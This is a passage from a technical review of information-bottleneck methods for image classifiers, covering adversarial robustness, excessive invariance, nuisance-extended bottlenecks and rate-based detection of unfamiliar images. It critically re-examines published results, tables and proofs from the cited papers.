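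The comparison is uneven because the top CIFAR-10 entry is a very large network trained with 300 million additional synthetic images. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack for a ResNet-18, which is similar in size to the distilled students. The network was trained with a fast form of adversarial training, without an information penalty or a teacher. Its accuracy is higher than that of InfoAT and HBaR, and only 1.44 points below that of joint distillation.

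The baselines differ between papers by more than most of the gains. A ResNet-18 with standard adversarial training scored 39.01% under AutoAttack in the experiments by Zhou and colleagues, 47.25% in the InfoAT experiments and 47.76% in those by Takahashi and colleagues. Zhou and colleagues' method reached 44.42% at best, which is below the other two baselines. IB-RAR's largest gains, on CIFAR-100, were also over a weak baseline, an adversarially trained WideResNet-28-10 that scored 9.74% under PGD. A slightly deeper network in the InfoAT experiments scored 27.67%. The penalties may therefore help only poorly trained networks.

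Even AutoAttack can overstate robustness by more than these methods improve it. The second entry on the leaderboard, MeanSparse, scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, but an attack adapted to its unusual activation step lowered this by 2.18 points, to 73.10%.

Using a larger network makes more difference than any of these penalties. InfoAT's AutoAttack accuracy rose by 3.19 points when moving from ResNet-18 to WideResNet-34-10, while InfoAT led TRADES by only 0.51 points on the larger network. Robust networks are also still less accurate on normal images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 96 of the leaderboard's CIFAR-10 networks with ordinary networks of the same or similar design and found an average loss of 7.59 percentage points. Joint distillation's 84.02% is about nine points below the 93.02% that Bunzel uses as the standard for an ordinary ResNet-18, so the clean teacher recovers only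 a small part of the accuracy lost through adversarial training.

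## Networks that keep more information about the input

The penalties described so far discourage a network from keeping extra information about the input, but a network can also fail because it ignores too much. For example, it may still answer "3" after someone redraws a 3 as a 5. This is the reverse of an ordinary adversarial example, in which the picture remains a 3 but the answer changes. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, call this failure excessive invariance and argue that it is a major cause of networks' vulnerability to attack.

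### Different pictures with the same output

Ordinary networks lose information at many layers, which makes it hard to work out what they ignored. Jacobsen and colleagues therefore built an invertible classifier, whose input can be recovered exactly from its output. The output is the same size as the input, so a digit image of 784 pixels becomes 784 numbers. The first ten, z_s, are the class scores, and the other 774, z_n, are not used to classify the image.

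To see what the classifier ignores, they combine z_s from one image with z_n from another and run the network backwards, which produces an image with exactly the same class scores as the first. When the first image is a 3, the new image would also show a 3 if the scores captured everything that defines the digit.

It generally looked like the second image instead. On both MNIST and ImageNet, Jacobsen and colleagues could combine almost any visible content with any set of class scores. On ImageNet, all 1,000 predicted probabilities stayed the same while the picture changed completely. The network was a reasonable classifier, with an ImageNet error of 29.5%, against 30.4% for ResNet-18. Jacobsen and colleagues also found the same failure in ResNet-152, which isn't invertible, by adjusting images over 3,000 gradient steps until the scores nearly matched.

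They give a simple example of how a network can be this insensitive to its input and still score perfectly. The task is to tell whether a point lies on a small or a large sphere in a high-dimensional space. A classifier that measures the distance from the centre using every coordinate except the last can reach 100% accuracy, because one coordinate rarely matters. But someone can move any point from the small sphere to the large one by changing only that coordinate, and the classifier's prediction will not change.

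Later studies confirm that the problem is common. *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) describes a 2023 study by Feather and colleagues, who generated images that matched a photograph's activations at a chosen layer in more than a dozen vision networks. When the images matched a deep layer, people named the object barely better than chance. Adversarial training helped most, but no method made the images as recognisable to people as they were to the networks. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) also found that such images from the late layers of single networks were unrecognisable. These images may understate the problem, because *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) used a gradient-free search and found changes that networks ignored much further from the original photographs.

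### Penalising label information in the unused part

Jacobsen and colleagues trace the failure to the cross-entropy loss. Since the network is invertible, the information about the label splits into two parts:

I(X;Y) = I(Y;z_s) + I(Y;z_n|z_s).

Cross-entropy training raises the first term. Once the class scores determine the label, the second term is zero and further training brings no gain. But z_n alone may still contain enough information to identify the label. On MNIST, a separate classifier that used only z_n had a test error of 0.34%, slightly lower than the 0.39% from the network's own class scores.

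The modified loss, independence cross-entropy, adds a second classifier that tries to predict the label from z_n. The main network learns to classify correctly from z_s and to make the second classifier fail. A further term encourages z_s and z_n to be independent. After training, swapping z_n between images changed the style of a digit but not which digit it was. The network's test error was 0.38%.

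The second classifier's error rose to 27.7%, compared with the 90% expected from guessing. Fano's inequality, which relates error rates to information, implies that z_n still held at least 1.6 of the label's 3.32 bits. Jacobsen and colleagues take the increase in error as a sign that they had removed most of the label information from z_n, but the error rate doesn't support this.

This matters because their theorem assumes that z_n holds no label information at all. It also assumes that altering the images doesn't add label information to z_n, and that z_s is no more informative about the label when combined with z_n than it is alone. If all three assumptions hold, the class scores keep all the label information that remains in a set of altered images.

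To test the loss, they added a shortcut to the MNIST training images. In one version, the position of a single pixel at the left edge revealed the digit. In the other, each digit had its own type of background texture. The test images had no marker pixel in the first version and randomly chosen textures in the second.

| Network and loss | Test error without the marker pixel | Test error with random textures |
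|---|---|---|
| ResNet, cross-entropy | 73.8% | 87.8% |
| Invertible network, cross-entropy | 57.1% | 73.7% |
| Invertible network, modified loss | 34.7% | 60.0% |

Jacobsen and colleagues report that their modified network improved on the ResNet by about 38 and 28 percentage points, but the two networks also differ in architecture. With the same architecture, the modified loss reduced the error by 22 and 14 points. This is still a large benefit, though the network continued to depend heavily on the shortcuts.

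### Why compression can make a network more invariant

A classifier for equally common 3s and 5s might have two clues to the class. A marker pixel always indicates the correct class in the training data, and the network reads the digit's shape correctly 90% of the time. A code that keeps only the pixel contains 1 bit of information about the picture and 1 bit about the label. Adding the shape raises the information about the picture to 1.47 bits but adds none about the label. Cross-entropy alone does not favour either code, whereas VIB and CEB penalise the extra 0.47 bits and so favour keeping only the pixel.

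The compressed network is then less sensitive, because no change to the shape, small or large, can affect its answer. Someone can redraw the 3 as a 5, and the answer will stay the same as long as the pixel does. The larger code would at least help detect redrawn pictures, because its two clues disagree on 90% of them and on only 10% of normal ones.

*Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) makes a similar point about linear classifiers. A linear classifier's sensitivity depends on the direction it amplifies most, while its invariance depends on the directions it shrinks most or removes. If a layer multiplies one feature by 5 and another by 0.01, reducing both multipliers makes the layer less sensitive to the first feature but also brings the second closer to disappearing.

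There is good evidence that training against small changes can have this side effect. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, tested an MNIST classifier that was proven to keep the correct original label for 87% of the test images under any change within an l∞ limit of 0.4. But a change of that size is often enough to turn one digit into another. On 50 images that one of the researchers edited by hand within the limit, the classifier agreed with human judges only 12% of the time. Adversarial training with limits below 0.1 also made networks more vulnerable to such edits than an undefended network.

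Adversarial training isn't an information penalty, so this is only indirect evidence about compression. Adversarial training may also have the opposite effect on internal representations. Tramèr and colleagues cite Engstrom and colleagues, who found it hard to construct images of different classes with nearly the same scores for a robust network. This fits Feather and colleagues' finding that adversarial training made the matched images easier to recognise.

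### The nuisance-extended bottleneck

In *Enhancing Multiple Reliability Measures via Nuisance-extended Information Bottleneck*, Jeong, Yu and colleagues (2023) keep the bottleneck on the representation used for classification and add a second representation for the rest of the image.

Most threat models limit how much an attacker can change each pixel. A more unusual one lets the attacker turn the image X into any X̂ that is equally informative about the label Y, so that I(X̂;Y) = I(X;Y). The attacker tries to make the network's representation of X̂ as uninformative about the label as possible. If several clues each identify the class, the attacker can remove all but one. A network that relies on a single clue will fail whenever the attacker removes that clue, so a safe network has to use them all.

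Jeong and colleagues intend X̂ to keep its meaning, but the constraint as written doesn't require this. An attacker who redrew every 3 as a 5 and every 5 as a 3 would preserve the mutual information exactly, although the labels would be wrong.

Searching over all permitted changes is infeasible, so they don't simulate the attacker. They train the encoder to produce a representation Z for the label and a nuisance representation Z_n for everything else, making

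I(Z;Y) − β I(X;Z) − I(Z_n;Y) + α I(X;Z,Z_n)

as large as possible. The first two terms are the ordinary bottleneck. The third removes label information from Z_n, and the last requires Z and Z_n together to describe the whole image. Any clue to the label therefore has to go into Z.

A lemma in the paper gives three conditions under which Z keeps all the label information in an altered image: Z and Z_n together determine the image, Z_n carries no information about the label, and Z and Z_n are independent. The lemma is false as stated. For example, suppose Z and Z_n are independent coin flips and the label is whether they match. All three conditions hold, but Z alone carries no information about the label. The lemma would be true if Z_n were independent of Z and the label jointly. The error may matter little in practice, because training also rewards Z for predicting the label. A more practical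 problem is that training enforces the conditions only on normal images, while the lemma requires them to hold for altered ones.

### The training loss

The loss replaces each information term with something a network can compute:

loss = VIB loss + α × reconstruction loss + nuisance loss + independence loss.

- The VIB loss applies to Z, with β = 0.0001.
- For the reconstruction loss, a decoder rebuilds the image from Z and Z_n. The loss is the squared error divided by the squared length of the image, with α = 10.
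- For the nuisance loss, a small classifier learns to predict the label from Z_n, while the encoder learns to make that classifier give every class the same probability.
- For the independence loss, another small network tries to distinguish pairs of Z and Z_n from draws of a standard Gaussian, while the encoder learns to make them indistinguishable.

For convolutional networks, a second reconstruction loss compares features of the original and rebuilt images. For vision transformers, which process an image as a grid of patches, a measure of structural similarity replaces the squared error.

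### Results on corrupted images

Jeong and colleagues trained small vision transformers on uncorrupted CIFAR images and tested them on images corrupted in the same ways as ImageNet-C. AugMix and PixMix are data augmentation methods, and PixMix also uses an extra set of patterned images.

| Method | CIFAR-10, normal | CIFAR-10, corrupted (average) | CIFAR-10, strongest corruption | CIFAR-100, corrupted (average) |
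|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 6.08% | 16.0% | 26.5% | 41.3% |
| VIB | 5.98% | 15.2% | 24.9% | 42.2% |
| AugMix | 6.52% | 15.1% | 23.9% | 39.0% |
| Nuisance-extended bottleneck | 4.97% | 12.3% | 19.5% | 35.8% |
| PixMix | 5.43% | 10.3% | 14.9% | 32.0% |
| Nuisance-extended bottleneck with PixMix | 4.67% | 8.08% | 11.4% | 28.8% |

The fall in error from 26.5% to 19.5% applies only to the strongest corruptions. Across all strengths, the error fell from 16.0% to 12.3%, still a clear improvement over VIB. PixMix alone did better, and combining the two methods did better still. The gains were much smaller on ImageNet, where the corruption score improved from 65.9 to 65.2 for one transformer and from 58.6 to 57.5 for a larger one.

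On ResNet-18, the method reduced the average error on corrupted CIFAR-10 images from 26.1% to 23.3%, but raised the error on normal images from 5.71% to 7.07%. Jeong and colleagues also changed one part of the method at a time:

| Version of the method (ResNet-18) | Error on normal images | Error on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| Full method, β = 0.0001 | 7.07% | 23.3% |
| β = 0.001 | 7.32% | 24.5% |
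| β = 0.01 | 7.38% | 26.3% |
| No reconstruction loss | 8.29% | 29.2% |
| No feature-based reconstruction loss | 7.95% | 28.6% |
| No nuisance loss | 8.01% | 24.1% |
| No independence loss | 7.31% | 22.4% |

These results are the most direct evidence here that stronger compression can do harm. Raising β a hundredfold eliminated the advantage over cross-entropy on corrupted images. The two reconstruction losses mattered far more than the nuisance loss, and removing the independence loss helped. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from making the network retain enough information to rebuild the image, and less from keeping label information out of Z_n.

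Evidence on VIB itself is mixed. VIB slightly reduced the error on corrupted CIFAR-10 images but slightly increased it on CIFAR-100. On corrupted MNIST digits, the average error was 34.5% with cross-entropy, 37.6% with VIB and 29.8% with the nuisance-extended bottleneck.

### Results on unfamiliar images and attacks

Training pushes the nuisance representation Z_n towards a standard Gaussian, so a value far from zero suggests an unfamiliar image. Jeong and colleagues add −½‖Z_n‖² to a confidence score for the class prediction and flag the image if the total is low.

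The main test, called OBJECTS, is demanding because corrupted CIFAR-10 images and some ImageNet photographs count as normal. The unfamiliar images are digits, clothing, textures and corrupted CIFAR-100 images. The average AUROC was 0.872, compared with 0.784 for an earlier method, SEM.

With the confidence score alone, the average AUROC was 0.773 for a cross-entropy network, 0.799 for VIB and 0.824 for the new network. VIB with this score was already slightly ahead of SEM. Adding the nuisance score raised the new network's average to 0.872, with by far the largest gain on textures. A little over half of the headline gain therefore came from Z_n.

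Even so, at a threshold that classified 95% of one group correctly, the detector misclassified between 48% and 75% of the other, depending on the data set. The nuisance score also didn't help with near OOD images. In a simpler test with CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar data, the AUROC was 0.86 with or without the score, compared with 0.88 for VIB. This makes sense if Z_n mainly records style, because the two data sets contain similar photographs of different things.

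To measure adversarial robustness, Jeong and colleagues used randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the most common answer. If the answer is consistent enough, a theorem guarantees that no change below a certain l2 length can alter it. At a length of 0.1, the guaranteed accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 56.8%, compared with 39.6% for VIB. Misleading gradients can't inflate this figure, but the guarantee covers only very small changes. By comparison, changing every colour value by 8/255, with pixel values from 0 to 1, gives an l2 length of about 1.74.

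### Worst-case information and invertible bottlenecks

Zhu, Zhang and Evans (2020), in *Learning Adversarially Robust Representations via Worst-Case Mutual Information Maximization*, train a representation without labels to carry as much information about its input as possible, even after an attacker has changed the images to reduce that information. They prove that with ten equally common classes, robust accuracy can't exceed (I + ln 2)/ln 10, where I is the worst-case information in nats. For the best adversarially trained network they tested, they estimated I at 1.08 nats, which gives a ceiling of 77%. The true ceiling may be higher, because their estimator is based on a lower bound. High information is necessary for robustness but doesn't guarantee it. On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained classifier using their representation reached 31.5% accuracy under PGD attack, compared with 15.1%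 using a representation trained to maximise information on normal images only. Ordinary adversarial training with labels reached 40.5%, and Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their networks aren't strongly robust.

Ardizzone, Rother and colleagues (2020) apply the information bottleneck to an invertible network in *Training Normalizing Flows with the Information Bottleneck for Competitive Generative Classification*. They add a tiny amount of noise to the pixels to make I(X;Z) finite. Without its constant terms, the information penalty is the negative log-likelihood of the image, so the network also learns how likely different images are. It retains orders of magnitude more information than VIB does. Their detector flags images with unusually low or unusually high likelihood, since unfamiliar images can receive either. At their preferred setting, the network misclassified 10.3% of CIFAR-10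 images, compared with 6.8% for VIB, but its confidence estimates were more accurate. The detector's AUROC averaged 0.69 on four kinds of unfamiliar image and was only 0.55 on shrunken ImageNet photographs. Mackowiak, Köthe and colleagues (2020) extended the method to ImageNet in *Generative Classifiers as a Basis for Trustworthy Image Classification*. Accuracy ranged from 67.3% with the most weight on the likelihood to 76.3% with the least. The network helped to detect attacked images, but it did not show the immunity to attack that others had reported on simpler data.

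### Where the two approaches conflict

In principle, one network can satisfy both objectives, because the bottleneck penalises unnecessary detail in Z while the nuisance methods penalise label information outside Z. Fischer's ideal code for ten classes holds exactly the 3.32 bits of the label, and a second representation could hold everything else about the image. Jeong and colleagues needed both penalties, because with β = 0 their encoder put most of the image into Z.

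The conflict is over clues that are useful but redundant or imperfect, such as the shape in the example of 3s and 5s. A bottleneck drops these clues to save bits, but a network needs them when the main clue fails. In Jeong and colleagues' experiments, as β rose, more of the visible content that identifies the object moved into Z_n, where the classifier couldn't use it.

The nuisance methods don't rule out shortcuts either. In the same example, let Z hold the marker pixel and let Z_n hold whether the pixel and the shape agree. Z and Z_n are independent, together they determine both clues, and Z_n alone carries no information about the label. This network meets every condition on the training data and still classifies by the pixel alone. If someone removes the pixel, Z becomes useless and the information about the shape ends up in Z_n. Something similar may explain part of the 34.7% error that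 remained when Jacobsen and colleagues removed the marker pixel from their digits.

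## The rate as a signal for unfamiliar images

A VIB network computes a rate for every image it classifies, and an unusually high rate can be a sign that the image is unfamiliar. This can work even if the network does not resist attacks or classify the unfamiliar image sensibly. In *Uncertainty in the Variational Information Bottleneck* (2018), Alexander Alemi, Ian Fischer and Joshua Dillon tested the idea on pictures of clothing. The rate detected unfamiliar images better than an ordinary network's confidence did in that test, but plain VIB later did badly on photographs.

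### What the rate measures

The rate compares an image's distribution of codes, p(z|x), with the reference distribution r(z). It splits into two parts:

rate = average of −log r(z) over the image's codes − entropy of p(z|x).

The first part is large when the codes fall where the reference has low density. The second depends only on how widely the codes spread. If every image's codes have the same spread, the rate ranks images by how rare their codes are.

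The rate works best as a signal when training also fits the reference distribution to the codes, so that r(z) estimates how common each region of the code space is. Estimating a density over a three-dimensional code is far easier than estimating one over 784 pixels, but the estimate can't reflect anything the encoder has discarded.

Predictive entropy, the entropy of the predicted class probabilities, measures how evenly the network divides its prediction between classes. It can disagree with the rate in both directions. Suppose the reference consists of ten equally weighted Gaussians with a standard deviation of 1, one for each class of clothing, and each image's codes also have a standard deviation of 1. A typical handbag, at the centre of an isolated cluster, has a rate of ln 10, or 2.3 nats. An odd handbag, 4 units further out on the side away from the other classes, has a rate of 2.3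 + 4²/2 = 10.3 nats, but its entropy is close to zero because no other class is plausible.

The pullover and coat clusters are 2 units apart. For a garment halfway between them, the network gives each of the two classes a probability of one half, so the entropy is 1 bit. The rate is at most 2.1 nats, no higher than for the typical handbag, because both clusters are close to the garment.

In their test set, Alemi, Fischer and Dillon found an image of a handbag with an unusually long handle that had a confident prediction and a high rate. They also found images with low rates and predictions split between two classes. An ordinary network's predicted probabilities can't separate these cases, although distances between its internal features might.

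### Clothes, digits and mirror images

The test used Fashion-MNIST. The VIB encoder was a small wide residual network that produced a three-dimensional Gaussian for each image, and the reference was a learned mixture of 200 such Gaussians. The baseline used the same residual network with an ordinary classifier on top. VIB reached 92.8% accuracy and the baseline reached 92.9%.

The unfamiliar images were random noise, MNIST digits, and clothing images from the test set flipped horizontally or vertically. Flipping leaves many of an image's statistics unchanged, so the flipped images should be harder to detect than digits or noise.

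Alemi, Fischer and Dillon also tried temperature scaling, which divides the baseline's class scores by a constant T before the softmax. They set T to 100 after training. The table gives AUROCs, and its last row is for detecting the network's mistakes on normal clothing images.

| What the detector looks for | Baseline, entropy | Baseline, entropy with T = 100 | VIB, entropy | VIB, rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
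| Random noise | 0.873 | 0.992 | 0.908 | 0.976 |
| MNIST digits | 0.732 | 0.889 | 0.832 | 0.927 |
| Horizontal flips | 0.660 | 0.678 | 0.657 | 0.687 |
| Vertical flips | 0.856 | 0.921 | 0.864 | 0.897 |
| The network's own errors | 0.913 | 0.747 | 0.912 | 0.847 |

The rate beat the unscaled baseline on all four kinds of unfamiliar image. Its clearest success was on digits, where it also beat temperature scaling. Temperature scaling did better on noise and vertical flips. The two were practically equal on horizontal flips, where the scaled baseline reached 0.689 using its highest class probability as the score instead of its entropy. Overall, the rate was a good signal, but temperature scaling, a one-line change to an ordinary network, was about as good. Temperature scaling also made the VIB network's entropy a better signal, though the paper gives no figures for this.

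The detectors scored low on horizontal flips mainly because most flipped images, such as a mirrored T-shirt, still look ordinary. Only sandals, sneakers and ankle boots showed a marked rise in rate, because the shoes in the data set all point the same way. A detector that was perfect on those three classes and no better than chance on the other seven would have an AUROC of about 0.65.

Why does temperature scaling help with unfamiliar images and hurt so much with errors? When T is large compared with the class scores, the entropy over C classes is approximately

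ln C − (variance of the scores) / 2T².

The scaled entropy therefore ranks images by how widely their class scores vary. On these data, unfamiliar images generally produced less variation. But suppose one image scores 10 for one class and 0 for the other nine, and a second scores 10 for two classes and 0 for the other eight. The variances are 9 and 16, so the scaled entropy ranks the second image as more familiar, even though two classes tie for its top score. Without scaling, the entropy is nearly zero for the first image and about 1 bit for the second.

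The rate is a weaker signal of errors than entropy because many mistakes involve images of ordinary clothes that fall between two classes, and these images need not have a high rate.

A high rate also doesn't prove that an image came from another source. In a version with a two-dimensional code, Alemi, Fischer and Dillon ranked 10,000 normal and 10,000 vertically flipped images by rate. Only five of the ten images with the highest rates were flipped. The others included two images each showing two pairs of trousers, and two of unusual coats. These might be useful to someone checking data by hand, but they count as false alarms when a detector is scored.

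### Detection with the conditional entropy bottleneck

Fischer ran a similar test with a four-dimensional code and a label-free reference mixture of 240 Gaussians. For the CEB network, Fischer trained the mixture with a separate optimiser so that it could not influence the encoder.

This test added adversarial images, which Fischer made with the Carlini–Wagner l2 attack. He used the default settings from CleverHans, a software library of attacks. The score is entropy for the ordinary network and the rate for the others.

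| | Ordinary network | VIB, β ≈ 0.018 | VIB, β = 0.5 | CEB, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, random noise | 0.935 | 1.000 | 0.571 | 1.000 |
| AUROC, MNIST digits | 0.884 | 1.000 | 0.667 | 0.944 |
| AUROC, vertical flips | 0.886 | 1.000 | 0.527 | 0.907 |
| AUROC, adversarial images | 0.907 | 1.000 | 0.987 | 0.997 |
| Attacks that succeeded | 100% | 55.2% | 35.8% | 35.8% |

VIB with mild compression was the best detector in the table. It detected everything perfectly, although it was trained to keep more than the minimum necessary information. VIB with strong compression was close to chance on noise. Fischer concludes that keeping more than the minimum may not harm detection, but that losing information about the label does. This is awkward for the paper's main hypothesis that poor detection is partly due to networks retaining too much information.

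Some of the published AUROCs can't be right, because they conflict with error rates in the same table. For CEB on vertical flips, the false positive rate is 0.0% at a true positive rate of 95%. Any detector with those rates has an AUROC of at least 0.95, whichever group counts as positive, but the published value is 0.907. By the same reasoning, strongly compressed VIB should have AUROCs of at least 0.83 on digits and 0.78 on vertical flips, well above the published values. If the error rates are correct, CEB detected flipped clothes better than its AUROC suggests, and strong compression harmed detection less. VIB would still have done poorly on noise, where its false positive rate was 80.6%.

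The perfect scores for mildly compressed VIB also need replication. A similar network reached only 0.897 on vertical flips two years earlier, and a slightly larger code and reference mixture don't obviously account for the difference.

The adversarial result is less impressive than it looks. Because the Carlini–Wagner attack penalises large changes to the image, it tends to stop just past a boundary between classes. Few normal images have codes there, which probably explains the high rates. The attack's objective also did not include the rate. A different attack might have moved the code into the middle of the wrong class, where the rate would be normal. And since most attacks on the strongly compressed networks failed, misleading gradients may have hindered the search, as they did in other tests of bottleneck networks.

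### The distance-aware bottleneck

Apostolopoulou, Eysenbach and colleagues (2024), in *A Rate-Distortion View of Uncertainty Quantification*, tested whether the rate still works on colour photographs, comparing plain VIB with a new method, the distance-aware bottleneck. The average rate is lowest when the reference matches the overall distribution of the training codes, so they treat the reference as a kind of centre for the training data and the rate as a distance from it.

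A single centre describes varied data poorly, so the distance-aware bottleneck learns k prototypes, q₁ to q_k, each a Gaussian over codes. An image x belongs to prototype j with weight

w_j ∝ π_j · exp(−α D(p(z|x)‖q_j)),

where π_j is the average weight of prototype j over the training images, and α determines how strongly the weights favour the nearest prototype. The warning score is the weighted average of the distances:

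score = Σ w_j D(p(z|x)‖q_j).

If an image is 1 and 4 nats from two equally common prototypes and α = 1, the weights are 0.95 and 0.05, and the score is 1.14 nats. An image 20 and 23 nats from them has the same weights but a score of 20.14 nats.

Training minimises the cross-entropy plus β times a penalty. The penalty combines α times the average score with the mutual information between images and their assigned prototypes. Each round has four steps:

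1. Update the encoder and decoder.
2. Recompute each image's weights.
3. Move the prototypes towards the images assigned to them.
4. Recompute how common each prototype is.

The method reduces to VIB with compression strength αβ when there is only one prototype, and it does no compression when every training image has its own prototype.

Apostolopoulou and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, and on CIFAR-100. CIFAR-100 is the harder case because its photographs are similar in style to those in CIFAR-10. The ensemble averages the predictions of five separately trained networks. SNGP replaces the last layer with an approximate Gaussian process, a model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training data.

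| Method | AUROC, SVHN | AUROC, CIFAR-100 | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.956 | 0.892 | 96.2% |
| Ensemble of five | 0.970 | 0.916 | 96.6% |
| SNGP | 0.971 | 0.908 | 95.9% |
| Plain VIB | 0.715 | 0.663 | 95.9% |
| Distance-aware bottleneck | 0.986 | 0.922 | 95.9% |

Plain VIB classified CIFAR-10 as well as the distance-aware bottleneck did, with almost exactly the same number of parameters, but it was much worse at detection than a network with no bottleneck. Its detection was also erratic, with a reported uncertainty of 0.081 in its SVHN score over ten training runs, compared with 0.004 for the distance-aware bottleneck.

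The number of prototypes can't explain this, because the new method had ten and the plain VIB network's reference mixture had ten Gaussians. Apostolopoulou and colleagues credit their training procedure and their comparison of whole code distributions, whereas plain VIB relies on a sampled code. In their plots, every prototype attracts some test images, mostly from one class. Some components of a mixture trained by gradient descent alone may well end up unused. The earlier clothing experiments used mixtures of 200 or more Gaussians, so a larger mixture would have been a fairer test of plain VIB.

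The VIB network's features may distinguish unfamiliar images even when its rate does not. In experiments by Jeong and colleagues, the confidence of a VIB network's predictions separated CIFAR-100 from CIFAR-10 with an AUROC of 0.88. The architectures differ, but this result suggests that the weak point is the reference distribution.

The distance-aware score also detects the network's errors well, with an AUROC of 0.930 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.951 for the ensemble and 0.897 for SNGP. Misclassified images tended to lie further from the prototypes than correctly classified ones, but closer than unfamiliar images did.

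On ImageNet, Apostolopoulou and colleagues attached the method to an existing ResNet-50, with 1,000 prototypes and an 80-dimensional code, and used the 2,000 photographs of ImageNet-O as the unfamiliar images. The AUROC was 0.743 when they also retrained the ResNet-50 and 0.732 when they left it unchanged, compared with 0.642 for an ensemble. The ensemble was more accurate on normal images, at 78.4%, compared with 76.1% with retraining and 74.7% without. An AUROC of 0.74 is still far from reliable detection, but adding a prototype-based score to a finished network takes little extra work and seems to lose little compared with retraining it.

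Distances to prototypes are closely related to the Mahalanobis distance, which is used outside the bottleneck literature and measures how far apart two points are relative to the spread of the data. If an image's code distribution and a prototype are Gaussians with the same covariance, the KL divergence between them is half the squared Mahalanobis distance between their means. Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz, in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, compared detectors based on this distance across many large pretrained networks. Performance varied widely with the pretraining data and later fine-tuning, so a distance-based score's good result on one network is weak evidence that it will work well on another.

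### A bottleneck designed for detection

All of these networks learn their codes by classifying, which may be the wrong task for training a detector. *An Information Theoretical View for Out-of-Distribution Detection* argues that training for classification can compress away the information that detection needs. For example, a network that learns to separate cats from dogs by the shape of their ears can discard the details that would reveal a fox.

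Mondal, Jiang and Sundaramoorthi (2025), in *A Variational Information Theoretic Approach to Out-of-Distribution Detection*, change what the bottleneck has to preserve. Let Z be a feature from an ordinary trained network, and let S be 0 for familiar inputs and 1 for unfamiliar ones. They look for a noisy function T of the feature that makes

separation + λ [I(T;S) − β I(Z;T)]

as large as possible. The separation is the KL divergence between the distributions of T for familiar and unfamiliar inputs, added up in both directions. On its own it could grow without limit, so the bottleneck term limits how much of Z the new feature can retain. The weight λ determines how much the bottleneck term matters.

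Solving this requires an assumption about the features of unfamiliar inputs. Mondal and colleagues treat each feature separately, assume that its values are Gaussian for familiar inputs, and try several distributions for unfamiliar ones. The solutions resemble tricks that other researchers had found by experiment. With a heavy weight on the bottleneck, the best function flattens out at large values, much as the detector ReAct caps large activations. If the values for unfamiliar inputs have a heavy-tailed distribution, the best function sets small values to zero, as the detectors ASH and VRA do. This helps explain why different tricks suit different data.

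The practical detector is only loosely connected to the theory. It drops the noise and replaces the solutions with a function made of three straight segments, with seven adjustable parameters. The reshaped features pass through the network's final layer, which produces the class scores. The detection score is the logarithm of the sum of their exponentials, and it tends to be lower for unfamiliar inputs. A search chooses the seven parameters to maximise AUROC on a tuning set, so no information term enters the final detector directly.

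In an extended version, *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2025) test the detector on the OpenOOD benchmark, which compares methods on the same networks and images. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, the detector's average AUROC was 0.914, in joint third place behind a nearest-neighbour method at 0.922. With ImageNet it came first at 0.890, just ahead of ASH at 0.887, but it scored much higher on far OOD images (0.962) than on near ones (0.782).

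The method was the only one to rank in the top three on all four of the benchmark's familiar data sets. However, the tuning set contains examples of unfamiliar images, some from sources that also appear in the tests. The rate requires no such examples, so the two approaches suit somewhat different uses.

Mondal and colleagues also tested adversarial photographs not adapted to the detector. The detector's AUROC was 0.867 for images from AutoAttack but only 0.621 for images from PGD. The network's highest class probability, one of the simplest scores available, reached 0.824 and 0.625, respectively. A detector can thus do well on unfamiliar objects but add almost nothing to this simple score against a standard attack.

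### Sensitivity as a score for ordinary networks

Other recent scores use information theory without a bottleneck. *An Information-theoretical Framework for Understanding Out-of-distribution Detection...* analyses detectors built on CLIP, a network that matches images with text, and shows that they in effect estimate pointwise mutual information. When the reference distribution is exact, the rate is the average pointwise mutual information, log [p(z|x)/p(z)], between an image and its codes.

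*Fisher-Rao Sensitivity for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Neural Networks* (Nguyen, Bertrand and colleagues, 2026) measures how much a network's prediction would change if its weights changed slightly, and reports that this sensitivity is higher for unfamiliar inputs. A plausible reason is that training sets the weights so that predictions on familiar inputs are stable, but does nothing to stabilise predictions on other inputs. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a related measure, the curvature of a network's output with respect to its features.

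The sensitivity score is the trace of the Fisher information matrix. For the weights of a final linear layer followed by a softmax, it has a simple form:

trace = ‖f‖² · (1 − Σ p_i²),

where f is the list of features entering the layer and the p_i are the predicted probabilities. The first factor is the magnitude of the features and the second is the uncertainty of the prediction. If ‖f‖² is 100, a prediction split evenly between two classes scores 50, and a prediction of 99% against 1% scores about 2.

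A product is small whenever either factor is small, so an image like the long-handled handbag, with unusual features and a confident prediction, could score close to zero. Nguyen and colleagues address this with a second derivation that adds the signals instead of multiplying them, so the detector can flag unusual features even when the prediction is confident. It needs no noisy encoder or information penalty, and they describe it as competitive with the best existing methods.

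## Setting the threshold from normal data: a 2026 study on digits

The AUROC summarises performance across all thresholds, but a working detector needs a specific one. Designers usually set it from normal data alone, because nobody can collect examples of every strange input in advance. *VNDUQE* (Gondkar, Radha and Deng, 2026) did this with a VIB network trained on handwritten digits. The study is small, but it illustrates most of the method's difficulties.

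The intended application is an industrial classifier that looks for structural defects in the results of computer simulations. When it encounters a new kind of defect, it should request another simulation. This can take hours or days, so false alarms waste a lot of time.

### The procedure and the experiment

Setting a threshold this way takes three steps:

1. Compute the score, such as the rate, for a set of normal images.
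2. Find the 95th percentile, the value that 5% of these scores exceed.
3. Flag any new image whose score exceeds that value.

If new normal images resemble the old ones, the detector will flag about 5% of them.

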